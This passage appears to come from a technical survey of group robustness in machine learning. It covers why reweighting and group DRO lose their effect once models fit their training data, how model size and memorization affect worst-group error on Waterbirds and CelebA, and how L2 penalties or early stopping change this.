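Zhai and colleagues checked the theorem on six images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five 0s in one group and a single 1 in the other. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters by ERM, reweighting and group DRO. In all three runs, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same point, about 0.63 from the origin. The experiment did not test how well this shared solution works on new images. The theorem does not determine that either, since if ERM found a solution that served every group well, the other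 methods would find it too.

The argument so far assumes that the training loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues proved that it does if the steps are small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive number. For fixed weights and small steps, they showed that each step multiplies the weighted loss by at most

$$1-\eta\,w_{\min}\lambda_{\min},$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight and $\lambda_{\min}$ is a positive number that depends on the inputs. A very small weight can make training slow, but does not stop it from fitting the example.

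### Logistic loss and the max-margin classifier

Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss or its multiclass version. With labels of 1 and −1, let $z_i=y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$ be the score of example $i$, which is positive if the model classifies it correctly. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z_i})$. Byrd and Lipton noted that once a model has fitted its data, scaling up its parameters always lowers this loss, because it raises every score. *From Approximation to Emergence* contrasts this with regression, where the squared loss has finite solutions that training can reach. Under the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

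The direction is enough to determine the predicted class, because rescaling the parameters does not change the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under unweighted gradient descent it converges to that of the max-margin classifier,

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

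This classifier separates the two classes with the largest possible distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. This distance is not a term in the objective, so the bias toward maximizing it comes from gradient descent.

This happens because, for a large score $z$, both the loss and the strength of an example's pull on the parameters are close to $e^{-z}$. Suppose that, with parameters of length 1, one example has a score of 1 and another a score of 1.5. If the parameters grow to length 20 in the same direction, the scores become 20 and 30, and the first example pulls $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as hard as the second. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors, have any real influence on the parameters' direction. That direction becomes a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, a property that identifies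 the max-margin classifier.

A weight cannot compete with this exponential effect. Multiplying an example's loss by $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log w)},$$

which is the same as subtracting $\log w$ from its score. For the weight ratio of 62 in Waterbirds, $\log 62$ is about 4.1, so reweighting has the effect of requiring scores about 4.1 higher for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. This is a strong requirement when typical scores are around 5, but a negligible one when they are in the thousands.

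Xu and colleagues proved that with fixed example weights between $1/M$ and $M$, where $M$ is any constant above 1, the trained classifier's direction still converges to that of the max-margin classifier, and the weights affect only the speed. Their bound on the remaining distance contains a term that is smallest when each example's weight matches its share in the combination of support vectors that forms the max-margin classifier. Weights can therefore speed up training by emphasizing examples near the boundary.

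Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training. They proved that the limit must be the max-margin classifier if the training loss goes to zero, the classifier's direction converges, and no example's weight fades to zero. They also proved that the first two conditions hold if each example's weight settles at a positive value and the training steps are small. Both theorems again assume linearly independent inputs.

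The result also depends on how quickly the loss falls as scores grow. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the max-margin classifier for many losses that fall faster than any power of the score, but found that this fails for losses with heavier tails. Some later methods use heavier-tailed losses so that the weights keep their effect.

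### How slowly the limit arrives

Soudry and colleagues also worked out the speed of convergence. After $t$ steps, the parameters are

$$\theta^{(t)}=\hat\theta\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and its limit shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. The boundary can therefore keep moving long after the loss has become tiny.

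The two-point example shows what this means for weights. Its max-margin classifier is $(0,1,-1)$, the same as the solution under squared loss. With a learning rate of 0.5 and many steps, logistic training gives approximately

$$\theta^{(t)}\approx(0,\ \log t-1.39,\ 1.39-\log t)$$

for equal weights and

$$\theta^{(t)}\approx(0.73,\ \log t-1.53,\ 2.26-\log t)$$

for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The effect of the unequal weights on the first parameter never disappears. It merely becomes small relative to the other two parameters, which keep growing. After 10 million steps, the two directions, rescaled to length 1, are still about 0.045 apart. Reducing this distance to 0.01 would take more than $10^{28}$ steps.

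Zhai and colleagues had the same problem when they repeated the six-image demonstration with logistic loss for 10 million epochs. The training loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which stopped training before the methods reached their common limit. At that point, the directions found by reweighting and group DRO were still about 0.06 from ERM's, an angle of roughly 3 degrees.

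On real data, weights could thus still matter in a run that seems to have converged. The longest Waterbirds runs of Sagawa and colleagues took about 11,000 updates, and the logarithm of 11,000 is only 9.3, so a difference of 4.1 would still be substantial if scores grew as $\log t$. This calculation is rough because scores also depend on the scale of the features and may grow faster in a deep network. It also cannot by itself explain why group DRO kept an advantage on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, since training on CelebA took several times as many updates, which would raise $\log t$ only slightly.

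### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but it is approximately linear as long as they stay close to their starting values $\theta^{(0)}$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta^{(0)})+\big\langle\theta-\theta^{(0)},\ \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^{(0)})\big\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output at the start of training. The wider a network is, the less these gradients change during training. If the network is wide enough, the approximation holds throughout training, and the proof for linear models also applies to the network.

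Zhai and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks with squared loss. They compared a network trained by generalized reweighting with one trained by ERM from the same starting point. On any new input of length at most 1, the difference between their outputs eventually falls below a bound proportional to $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the hidden layers. Making the layers 16 times as wide halves the bound. The theorem holds with high probability over the random starting parameters. It requires small steps, linearly independent gradients and example weights that settle at positive values. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU because it has a kink at zero.

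While working on the proof, they found an error in an earlier proof that wide networks behave like linear models. They repaired it by setting all the output layer's weights to zero at the start. While those weights are zero, changes to the hidden layers don't affect the output, so the hidden layers' gradients are zero. The linear model that approximates the network therefore adjusts only the output layer and uses the last hidden layer as a fixed set of random features. In the limit that the theorem describes, the network fits its data without learning new features.

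Zhai and colleagues have no equivalence theorem for the common case of a wide network that fits its data under logistic loss without a penalty. Their proof relies on a linear approximation that is valid only near the starting parameters, and logistic loss drives the parameters infinitely far from there. The network's gradient grows with its parameters while a linear model's gradient stays the same, so the gap between the network and its approximation is unbounded. They proved a version for logistic loss with an L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters finite.

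### Whether group DRO meets the condition on weights

For linear models with squared loss, the argument from the span of the inputs works for any sequence of weights, provided the training loss goes to zero, so it covers group DRO even if the group weights never settle. The theorems for wide networks and logistic loss do place a condition on the weights. Zhai and colleagues observed that the group weights settled at positive values in their six-image runs, but they did not prove that group DRO always behaves this way.

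Under logistic loss, the group weights do not always settle at positive values. Each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of its accumulated loss, so this happens only if the differences between the groups' accumulated losses settle. Consider two groups of one example each, $(1,0)$ and $(5,1)$, both with label 1. The max-margin classifier is $(1,0)$, and only the first example is a support vector. The first example's loss falls roughly as $1/t$, so its accumulated loss grows without limit. The second example's loss falls roughly as $1/t^5$, so its accumulated loss stays finite, and the second group's weight shrinks towards zero.

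The direction still converges to the max-margin classifier in this case, because the second example has almost no influence. The condition on the weights is sufficient but not necessary. Group DRO may well have the same limit as ERM under logistic loss more generally, but Zhai and colleagues prove this only for runs in which the weights meet that condition.

*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis on representation learning, restates the theorems and explains why the weights must stay positive. Giving an example a weight of zero removes it from the training set, and the solution depends on which examples the set contains. In the two-point example with squared loss, removing the second example changes the result from $(0,1,-1)$ to $(0.5,0.5,0)$. Any positive weight on that example, however small, eventually gives $(0,1,-1)$. The theorems therefore do not cover subsampling, even though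 it balances the groups in the same proportions as reweighting.

### Other assumptions and real networks

Linearly independent inputs guarantee that a linear model can fit any set of labels, but the proof only needs the model to fit the labels in the training data. If one training image appears twice with the same label, the inputs are no longer independent, but a model can still fit them and the argument that there is only one reachable solution still works. Xu and colleagues showed that when a linear classifier cannot fit the data, its solution does depend on the weights. They split the data into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a part that it cannot. The weights determine the solution on the inseparable part and have no lasting effect on the rest. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights for a model with too few parameters to fit its data, where this choice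 has a lasting effect.

The small-step requirement is also stricter than necessary. For the two-point example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the proof by Zhai and colleagues allows a learning rate of at most 0.00625. The training reported in the table used a rate 80 times as large and still reached the predicted solution. Under squared loss, small steps serve only to ensure that the training loss goes to zero.

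The choice of training algorithm matters more. With random batches or momentum, each update is still a combination of training inputs, so the argument for squared loss still applies. *Contextures* extends the results to Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately, as long as the training loss goes to zero. However, Soudry and colleagues name Adam as an algorithm that changes the implicit bias.

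The two-point example supports their caution. With squared loss and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gradient step points in the direction $(0.8,0.9,-0.1)$. Adam makes the three changes equal in size, which gives $(1,1,-1)$. This direction is not a combination of $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, so Adam leaves the span at its first step. The weights might still not matter in the end, but showing this would take a different proof. This matters in practice because practitioners usually fine-tune language models such as BERT with a variant of Adam.

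The assumption furthest from practice is that the network stays nearly linear. Researchers call this "lazy" training because the features hardly change. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that results from this regime may not apply to ordinary networks, but defend studying the regime because it is one of the few in which proofs are possible. Ordinary networks do learn features, and the weights on training examples could affect which ones they learn. If the 56 waterbirds on land get more weight early in training, the network might come to rely more on the shape of the bird. Once its features have changed, the theorem does not guarantee that the network will return to the solution that ERM would have found.

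Outside the lazy regime, different runs may also converge to different solutions. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) reviews results for networks with one hidden layer, trained from very small initial parameters. Such a network can reach the solution with the smallest parameters if it has roughly $2^n$ hidden units or more for $n$ examples, but very probably does not if it has fewer. For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, $2^n$ has more than 1,400 digits, so any real network would fall below this threshold. These results concern mutually perpendicular inputs and do not involve example weights, but they show that what holds for linear models can fail even in small networks that fit their data.

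The theory of logistic loss in deep networks has similar gaps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that, outside limited settings, researchers don't know exactly which max-margin solution training reaches. Even for a network with two linear layers, they write, nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the best solution of the corresponding max-margin problem. If training can instead reach one of several local optima, different weights might lead to different ones.

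The ResNet50 experiments differ from the theorems in most of these ways, so group DRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds does not contradict the proofs. The proofs also do not establish why the two methods tied on CelebA, but they make the tie less surprising by showing that fitting the data makes the weights lose their influence in simpler models.

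## Model size and the memorization of small groups

The proofs don't explain why the trained model should perform poorly on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues studied this question in 2020 by varying model size, from models too small to fit every training example, where example weights still matter, to models that fit them all.

The experiments used reweighting instead of group DRO for simplicity. The results therefore apply to group DRO only to the extent that the two methods behave alike once a model fits its training data, which the proofs suggest they do.

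### Small and large models under reweighting

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10, a ten-layer residual network, at widths from 1 to 96. Wider networks have more channels in each layer. For Waterbirds, they used a fixed ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They multiplied its output for each image by a random matrix and set negative values to zero, which can produce any number of "random features". They then fitted a logistic regression without a penalty to between 1 and 10,000 of these features.

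The table gives worst-group test error in percent. The reweighting columns compare the best small model with models large enough to fit all the training data. The last row comes from a simulation described in the next part.

| Data | Reweighting, best small model | Reweighting, fitted models | ERM, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | over 60 | over 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | about 44 |
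| Simulation | 28.5 | about 55 | over 48 |

The small models had lower worst-group test error than the large models, even though they made many training errors. Worst-group training error was 12.4% for the CelebA network with a width of 1 and 17.7% for the Waterbirds model with 90 random features. The large models made no training errors, but their test errors were highest on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land.

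Average test error showed the opposite trend. The small CelebA network had an average error of 11.3%, while the widest network trained with ERM had 4.6%. Someone who chose the model size by average accuracy would therefore pick one of the worst sizes for the smallest group.

Under ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, so these experiments do not show that greater size makes ERM worse. Greater size did remove the benefit of reweighting, as the proofs would predict, and large reweighted models did about as badly as large ERM models.

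These results also do not show that a large model has to fail. It could learn the same patterns as the small model and memorize only the training examples that the small model gets wrong, but training led to a different solution.

### Two properties of the data

To find out when this happens, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 training points. Each point has a label and a spurious attribute, each of which is either 1 or −1. The two agree for 2,700 points (90%), which form the majority, and disagree for the other 300, which form the minority.

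The input has 100 core numbers, each equal to the label plus noise with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers, each equal to the spurious attribute plus noise with a variance of 1. Averaging the core numbers reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1, and the average has the wrong sign 16% of the time. Averaging the spurious numbers reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average practically never has the wrong sign. The spurious attribute is therefore much easier to infer from the input than the label.

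Large random-feature models had low test error on the majority and high test error on the minority. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. The harm from greater size therefore depended on the spurious features.

The effect of model size on worst-group error also depended on two properties of the data, the majority's share of the training points and what Sagawa and colleagues call the spurious-core information ratio. When the majority and minority had equal shares, models large enough to fit the training data had lower worst-group error than all smaller models. The spurious-core information ratio is the variance of the core noise divided by the variance of the spurious noise, and it is 100 in the dataset above. Small models outperformed large ones only when the ratio was at least 1, and their advantage grew with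 it. Greater size hurt the worst group only when both properties were high enough, but it lowered average error in every case.

### Counting the points to memorize

Sagawa and colleagues explain these results by a bias toward memorizing as few training points as possible. A model memorizes a point when it fits that point using details specific to it, such as its noise, that don't help classify other points.

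If training favors solutions that memorize fewer points, it can favor the spurious feature over the core feature. Suppose there are 900 majority points and 100 minority points, and the spurious feature gives the attribute exactly. A model that uses only this feature classifies the majority points correctly and has to memorize the 100 minority points. Suppose also that the core feature is the label (+1 or −1) plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. It has the wrong sign for 15.9% of the points in each group, so a model that uses only the core feature has to memorize about 160 points.

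Changing either property can reverse the result. With 800 majority and 200 minority points, the spurious feature leaves 200 points to memorize, while the core feature still leaves about 160. If the groups stay at 900 and 100 but the spurious feature is as noisy as the core feature, the spurious feature leads to the wrong label for about 143 majority points and 84 minority points. That leaves about 227 points to memorize, again more than the 160 left by the core feature.

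This count treats a point as either fitted or not and considers only one feature at a time. A trained classifier can combine both features, and the max-margin classifier must keep every point at a distance from its boundary. Sagawa and colleagues therefore analyzed a linear model in which they could calculate exactly how much memorization increases the norm of the weights.

### The cost of memorization in a linear model

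In the linear model, each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. Each noise feature has variance $\sigma^2/N$, so a point's noise vector has a squared length close to $\sigma^2$. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different points are almost perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one training point's noise vector to the parameters changes that point's score but hardly changes the scores of other points, including new ones.

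With enough noise features, a linear classifier can fit all the training data, and both reweighting and ERM lead to the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest parameters $w$ that keep every score $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ at 1 or above. Let $s_i$ be the amount by which the core and spurious features alone leave point $i$ short of that score:

$$s_i=\max\{0,\ 1-y_i(w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core},i}+w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu},i})\}.$$

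The noise features have to make up the shortfall. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular, the smallest change that does so is to add $y_i s_i/\sigma^2$ times the noise vector of point $i$ to the parameters. This increases their squared length by $s_i^2/\sigma^2$. Finding the max-margin classifier therefore amounts to minimizing

$$w_{\text{core}}^2+w_{\text{spu}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i^2 .$$

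In a small model, reweighting makes 100 minority points count as much as 900 majority points. In a large model, every training point counts equally toward the total amount of memorization, even if training used reweighting, so a solution that suits the majority requires less memorization.

With the 900 and 100 points from the count and $\sigma^2=1$, the lowest total is about 361 for the spurious feature alone and 463 for the core feature alone, so the spurious feature still gives the lower total when the classifier needs a margin. Using both features brings the total to its overall minimum of about 225, with a weight of 0.56 on the core feature and 0.68 on the spurious one. That classifier misclassifies about 1% of new majority points and 58% of new minority points. The minority error is close to the 55% in the simulation, which had the same proportions.

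The average error of this classifier is about 7%, compared with 16% for the core feature alone. Relying on the spurious feature therefore lowers the average error but raises the worst-group error. If there were 500 points on each side, the spurious feature would help as many points as it hurt, so its best weight would be zero and the error would be 16% in every group. This is why Sagawa and colleagues then tested subsampling, which changes the number of points instead of their weights.

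### The theorem and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error of the max-margin classifier is at least 2/3, with high probability, if the number of noise features is large enough and the data meet these conditions:

- There are at least 2,000 majority points for every minority point, and at least 100 minority points.
- The core noise has a variance of at least 1.
- The spurious noise has a variance of at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority points.
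- The squared length of the noise vectors, $\sigma^2$, is at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

Without noise features, the classifier can't memorize. In this case, with exactly 2,000 majority points per minority point, core noise with a variance of 1 and no spurious noise, reweighting provably gives a worst-group error below 1/4 as the number of points goes to infinity. Reweighting gives both groups the same total weight, so the spurious attribute agrees with the label for half the weight and disagrees for the other half, and using it does not reduce the loss.

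These conditions are far more extreme than those in the image datasets. They require at least 200,000 majority points and, at that size, spurious noise with a standard deviation of no more than about 0.06. Waterbirds has only 19 images with the usual background for each image without it. The theorem proves that reweighting can fail badly in a large model and work in a small one. The simulation is better evidence that this also happens with less extreme data.

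Neither shows that noise is the reason a network needs larger parameters to use the core feature in photographs. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature could instead be accurate but complicated. A network might need larger parameters to recognize a bird than to recognize water, and a bias toward small parameters would then favor the background even if the bird were not a noisy signal. The number of memorized points would not capture this difference in parameter size.

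*Malign Overfitting* (2022) extends the theory beyond the max-margin classifier. It considers invariance, which roughly means that a classifier works equally well under different conditions, such as different backgrounds. In one simple setting, it proves that every learning rule that fits the training data with some margin, however small, fails to achieve invariance. An algorithm that leaves some training data unfitted succeeds in the same setting. So when a model fits all its training data, a better implicit bias would not always be enough to achieve invariance, though the proof does not cover networks trained on photographs.

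### Larger models under ordinary training

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) seems to conflict with these findings. Pham, Chan and colleagues trained models of different sizes by ERM, as someone without group labels would, and found that larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. They tested Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a second CelebA task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious attribute. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, and compared pretrained networks with ones trained from scratch.

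Increasing model size reduced worst-group error only in pretrained networks, and only on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where the error fell steadily as the models grew. On Waterbirds, going from ResNet18 to ResNet152 reduced it by about 18%. On both CelebA tasks, the error of pretrained networks hardly changed with size. Networks trained from random parameters did worse than pretrained ones, and their worst-group error stayed about the same at every size.

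Most of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in training objectives. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had higher worst-group error under reweighting, but Pham and colleagues did not reweight. When Pham and colleagues repeated the earlier setup with ERM, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as they added random features, then stayed near 50% beyond 1,000 features. On CelebA's hair-color task, it also ended close to 50%. Sagawa and colleagues had likewise found high worst-group error under ERM at all model sizes. Small models have no worst-group advantage over large ones under ERM because the average loss already favors the majority.

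Pretraining probably explains the improvement on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. A larger pretrained network has more capacity than a smaller one but may also start with better features, and these experiments do not separate the two effects. The networks trained from random parameters offer a partial test because they differ in size but have no pretrained features, and increasing their size did not help. This pattern is compatible with the memorization account. If better features make birds easier to recognize, a model using the core feature has fewer points to memorize.

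Even with this improvement, worst-group accuracy remains far below that of methods that use group labels. The ERM models that Pham and colleagues compared with group DRO had worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. These are about 45, 30 and 10 points below the earlier group DRO results with strong regularization or early stopping. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable and group DRO when they are available.

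### Theory for ordinary training

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) gave a mathematical argument for larger models in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* They studied regression, where the model predicts a number. The inputs had the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, but a different linear rule determined the output in each. They trained random-feature models by ERM and took the solution with the smallest parameters whenever many solutions fitted the data.

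Maity and colleagues proved exact formulas for the minority group's error in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features all grow in proportion. The effect of model size is hard to see from the formulas because they are so complicated, so the team plotted them. In the plots, making an overparameterized model larger reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. They did not prove this effect, so it is supported only for the parameter values they plotted.

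The trend was different for classification. In their simulations, larger models always had lower error on the majority. Their error on the minority was lower when the angle between the two groups' linear rules was below 90 degrees and higher when it was above. The angle probably matters because two linear rules at an angle of $\theta$ degrees give opposite labels to a fraction $\theta/180$ of inputs, if inputs point equally often in every direction. A model that learns the majority's rule more accurately will have a minority error closer to that fraction, which is above one half for an obtuse angle, such as two thirds at 120 degrees.

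Greater size could also hurt the minority in plain linear regression with little noise, but adding parameters to that model means adding input dimensions. With $n$ examples in $d > n$ dimensions, the smallest-norm solution that fits the data captures on average only $n/d$ of the squared length of the true rule. Maity and colleagues turned to random features because the model can then grow while the problem stays the same.

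In Maity and colleagues' data, unlike in Waterbirds, the two groups have different rules for the same inputs, so no single feature predicts the output correctly in both. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every group, and models fail by using the background instead. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem is about this choice between features, but Maity and colleagues' formulas are not, so both results can be correct.

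Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, include a core feature that predicts the label for all the data. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core part of an input with that of an unrelated input, such as replacing the boat in a picture with a truck and keeping the background. They then compute how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

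They found that a linear model with more examples than parameters and no penalty does not rely on the spurious feature, apart from random error. An L2 penalty changes this. Suppose that the core and spurious features both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and that the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength $\tau$, the best weight on the spurious feature is

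$$w_{\text{spu}}=\frac{\rho\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\rho^2}.$$

The weight on the spurious feature is zero without a penalty. With a correlation of $\rho=0.9$ and a penalty of $\tau=0.1$, it is about 0.23, and the weight on the core feature is about 0.73. Splitting the weight between two correlated features lets the model predict almost as well with smaller parameters. A very strong penalty pushes both weights toward zero. Bombari and Mondelli also proved, under further conditions, that the penalty with the lowest average test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature.

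They then showed that a very wide random-feature model behaves like a linear model with a penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. The nonlinear part of the random features gives each training point an almost separate direction, which the model can use to fit what the linear part does not. The noise features play the same role in the model of Sagawa and colleagues. The more nonlinear the features, the larger the effective penalty. In an experiment with two kinds of random features, the more nonlinear kind led to clear reliance on the spurious feature without any explicit penalty, while the almost linear kind led to practically none.

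ERM can therefore make a wide model rely on a spurious feature that a small linear model would not use. The small model does not use it here because the label is a linear function of the core feature plus unrelated noise, so the spurious feature adds no information. In the data of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is a noisy version of the label, so the spurious feature improves the average prediction at any model size. This is why small ERM models failed there too.

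### Features and the final classifier

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, argue that a network can learn good features and still have poor worst-group accuracy because its last layer combines them badly. They trained large networks by ERM and examined the features just before the final classifier. In two-dimensional plots of these features, examples from the same group formed reasonably distinct clusters, so the networks had kept information that could distinguish the groups.

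The outputs of the final layer also differed between groups by a consistent shift. A rare group's scores could be too low overall but still rank its examples usefully. Menon and colleagues tested both observations by correcting the networks after training. One correction trained a new final classifier on the fixed features, and the other set a separate decision threshold for each value of the spurious attribute. Both were competitive with methods that change the training itself. With a correction, larger models could also do better on the worst group.

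The threshold correction requires knowing the spurious attribute of each new example, so it is more useful as a diagnosis than as a general remedy. Menon and colleagues limit their claim to certain settings, but their result shows that a large network can fit its training data and still retain the features it needs for small groups.

The Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their small and large models used the output of the same fixed ResNet18. Worst-group error was 26.6% in a small model with 90 random features and at least 42.4% in the large models that fit the training data. The pretrained features were therefore good enough for the lower error, and the large models failed because of how they used them. This experiment cannot show whether the same is true of the CelebA networks, which learned their own features as their size varied.

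### Pretrained networks and balanced classes

*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, a newer study, tests larger models combined with class balancing. Class balancing needs no group labels because it gives each label equal representation but leaves the groups within a label uneven. The study fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent image network, and five sizes of BERT, ranging from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. It added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the label is whether an online comment is toxic and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic group, such as women or Muslims.

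When classes were balanced by a suitable method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. When classes were unbalanced or balanced by an unsuitable method, greater size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments. The method matters because removing examples from the larger class can also remove members of a small group within it, such as landbirds on water in Waterbirds.

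The study also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues. On Waterbirds, increasing model size helped much more with class balancing than without it. On CelebA, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not make larger ResNets better than smaller ones, although larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve. The effect of size thus depends on the network, its pretraining, and the data.

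*The Group Robustness is in the Details* describes the 2020 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues as evidence that increasing model size hurts the worst group under ERM, but those experiments found the harm when training reweighted examples by group. Neither the paper's own experiments nor those of Pham and colleagues test group reweighting in large pretrained networks. They show that increasing size need not hurt the worst group when training uses ERM or balances only the classes, but they do not show how much of the benefit of group weights a larger pretrained network would lose.

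On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising as models grew well beyond the size at which they first fit all their training data, while on CivilComments it fell slightly. The study suggests that the spurious-core information ratio may explain this difference, but it did not measure the ratio in any of the datasets.

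## How much regularization or early stopping is needed

An L2 penalty or a shorter training run can stop a large network from memorizing small groups without shrinking the network, provided that it leaves some of the training data unfitted. Theory gives a partial answer to how much must stay unfitted.

### Penalties and the remaining training loss

Zhai and colleagues extended their equivalence results to generalized reweighting with an L2 penalty of strength $\mu$ on the distance from the starting parameters:

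$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{(t)}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|_2^2 .$$

With any positive $\mu$, the solution depends on the weights, but the dependence can be tiny. Take a very wide network with squared loss, and suppose that penalized training ends with an average training loss below $\epsilon$. The theorem states that on any new input of length at most 1, the difference between this network's output and that of unpenalized ERM is eventually of order

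$$d^{-1/4}+\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is again the width of the hidden layers. As the width grows, only the $\sqrt\epsilon$ remains. The theorem needs small steps and linearly independent gradients, as before, but the weights no longer have to settle.

The square root is easiest to explain in a linear model. The gradient of the penalty is a multiple of $\theta-\theta^{(0)}$, so training still cannot leave the span of the inputs, where only one point $\theta^*$ fits all the labels. Let $r_i$ be the model's error on training example $i$. Within the span, small errors imply a small distance from $\theta^*$:

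$$\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\ \le\ \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\ \le\ \frac{2n\epsilon}{\lambda_{\min}} .$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $K$ of inner products $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$. This eigenvalue is close to zero when the inputs are nearly linearly dependent. Taking the square root gives a bound on the distance, which in turn bounds the change in any prediction.

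The two-point example, with inputs $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ and labels 1 and −1, shows the effect of different penalties. Training starts from zero, and the loss is the unweighted average over the two examples.

| Penalty $\mu$ | Predictions, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Training loss | Predictions, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 and −0.998 | 0.000002 | 0.999 and −0.990 | 0.00002 |
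| 0.1 | 0.83 and −0.83 | 0.014 | 0.92 and −0.42 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.60 and 0.13 | 0.36 |

With the smallest penalty, both weightings give almost the same fit. With a penalty of 1, the weights affect the fit more. Equal weights give predictions of $\frac13$ and $-\frac13$, which still have the right signs. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.60 and 0.13, so the model misclassifies the second example, which has the smaller weight. If each example were a group, group DRO would correct these weights. The losses are 0.08 and 0.64, so the algorithm would move weight to the second example, and its solution at this penalty has equal weights.

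For fixed weights and a start from zero, the predictions on the training set are

$$K\,(K+\mu W^{-1})^{-1}\,y,$$

where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The penalty enters only through the ratios $\mu/w_i$, and it has a large effect only if they are comparable to the eigenvalues of $K$. In Waterbirds, reweighting makes this ratio 62 times smaller for a waterbird on land than for a landbird on land, so the model fits the waterbird more closely.

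The formula also shows why no single penalty suits every model. If every input is multiplied by 10, the entries of $K$ are multiplied by 100, and so must the penalty be to have the same effect. Zhai and colleagues repeated their experiment on six handwritten digits with penalties of 0.1 and 10. With 0.1, the training loss still fell to almost zero and ERM, reweighting and group DRO reached the same parameters, while with 10, some loss remained and the three methods reached different parameters. In the two-point example, a penalty of 0.1 is enough for different weightings to give clearly different results.

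### Logistic loss and real networks

The version for logistic loss compares the penalized network with the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation. If the training loss falls below $\epsilon$, the two agree on the class of every new input that the max-margin classifier places far enough from its boundary. The required distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\log(2\epsilon)}$, so it shrinks as $\epsilon$ falls. This theorem requires the weights to converge to positive values.

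The guarantee tightens very slowly as the training loss falls. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the required distance by only about a third, whereas under squared loss the same reduction would lower the bound on the gap tenfold. Many new inputs may lie within that distance, so weights could still decide their classes even when the training loss is small.

The squared-loss theorem also constrains models less than its short form suggests. If all inputs have length at most 1, $\lambda_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1. For a linear model trained on 4,795 examples, the size of Waterbirds, the bound above then guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the average loss is below about one millionth. The average loss can also be low when errors on a small group are large. If a model predicted −1 for all 56 waterbirds on land, whose label is 1, and fitted everything else exactly, its average squared loss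 would be only 0.023.

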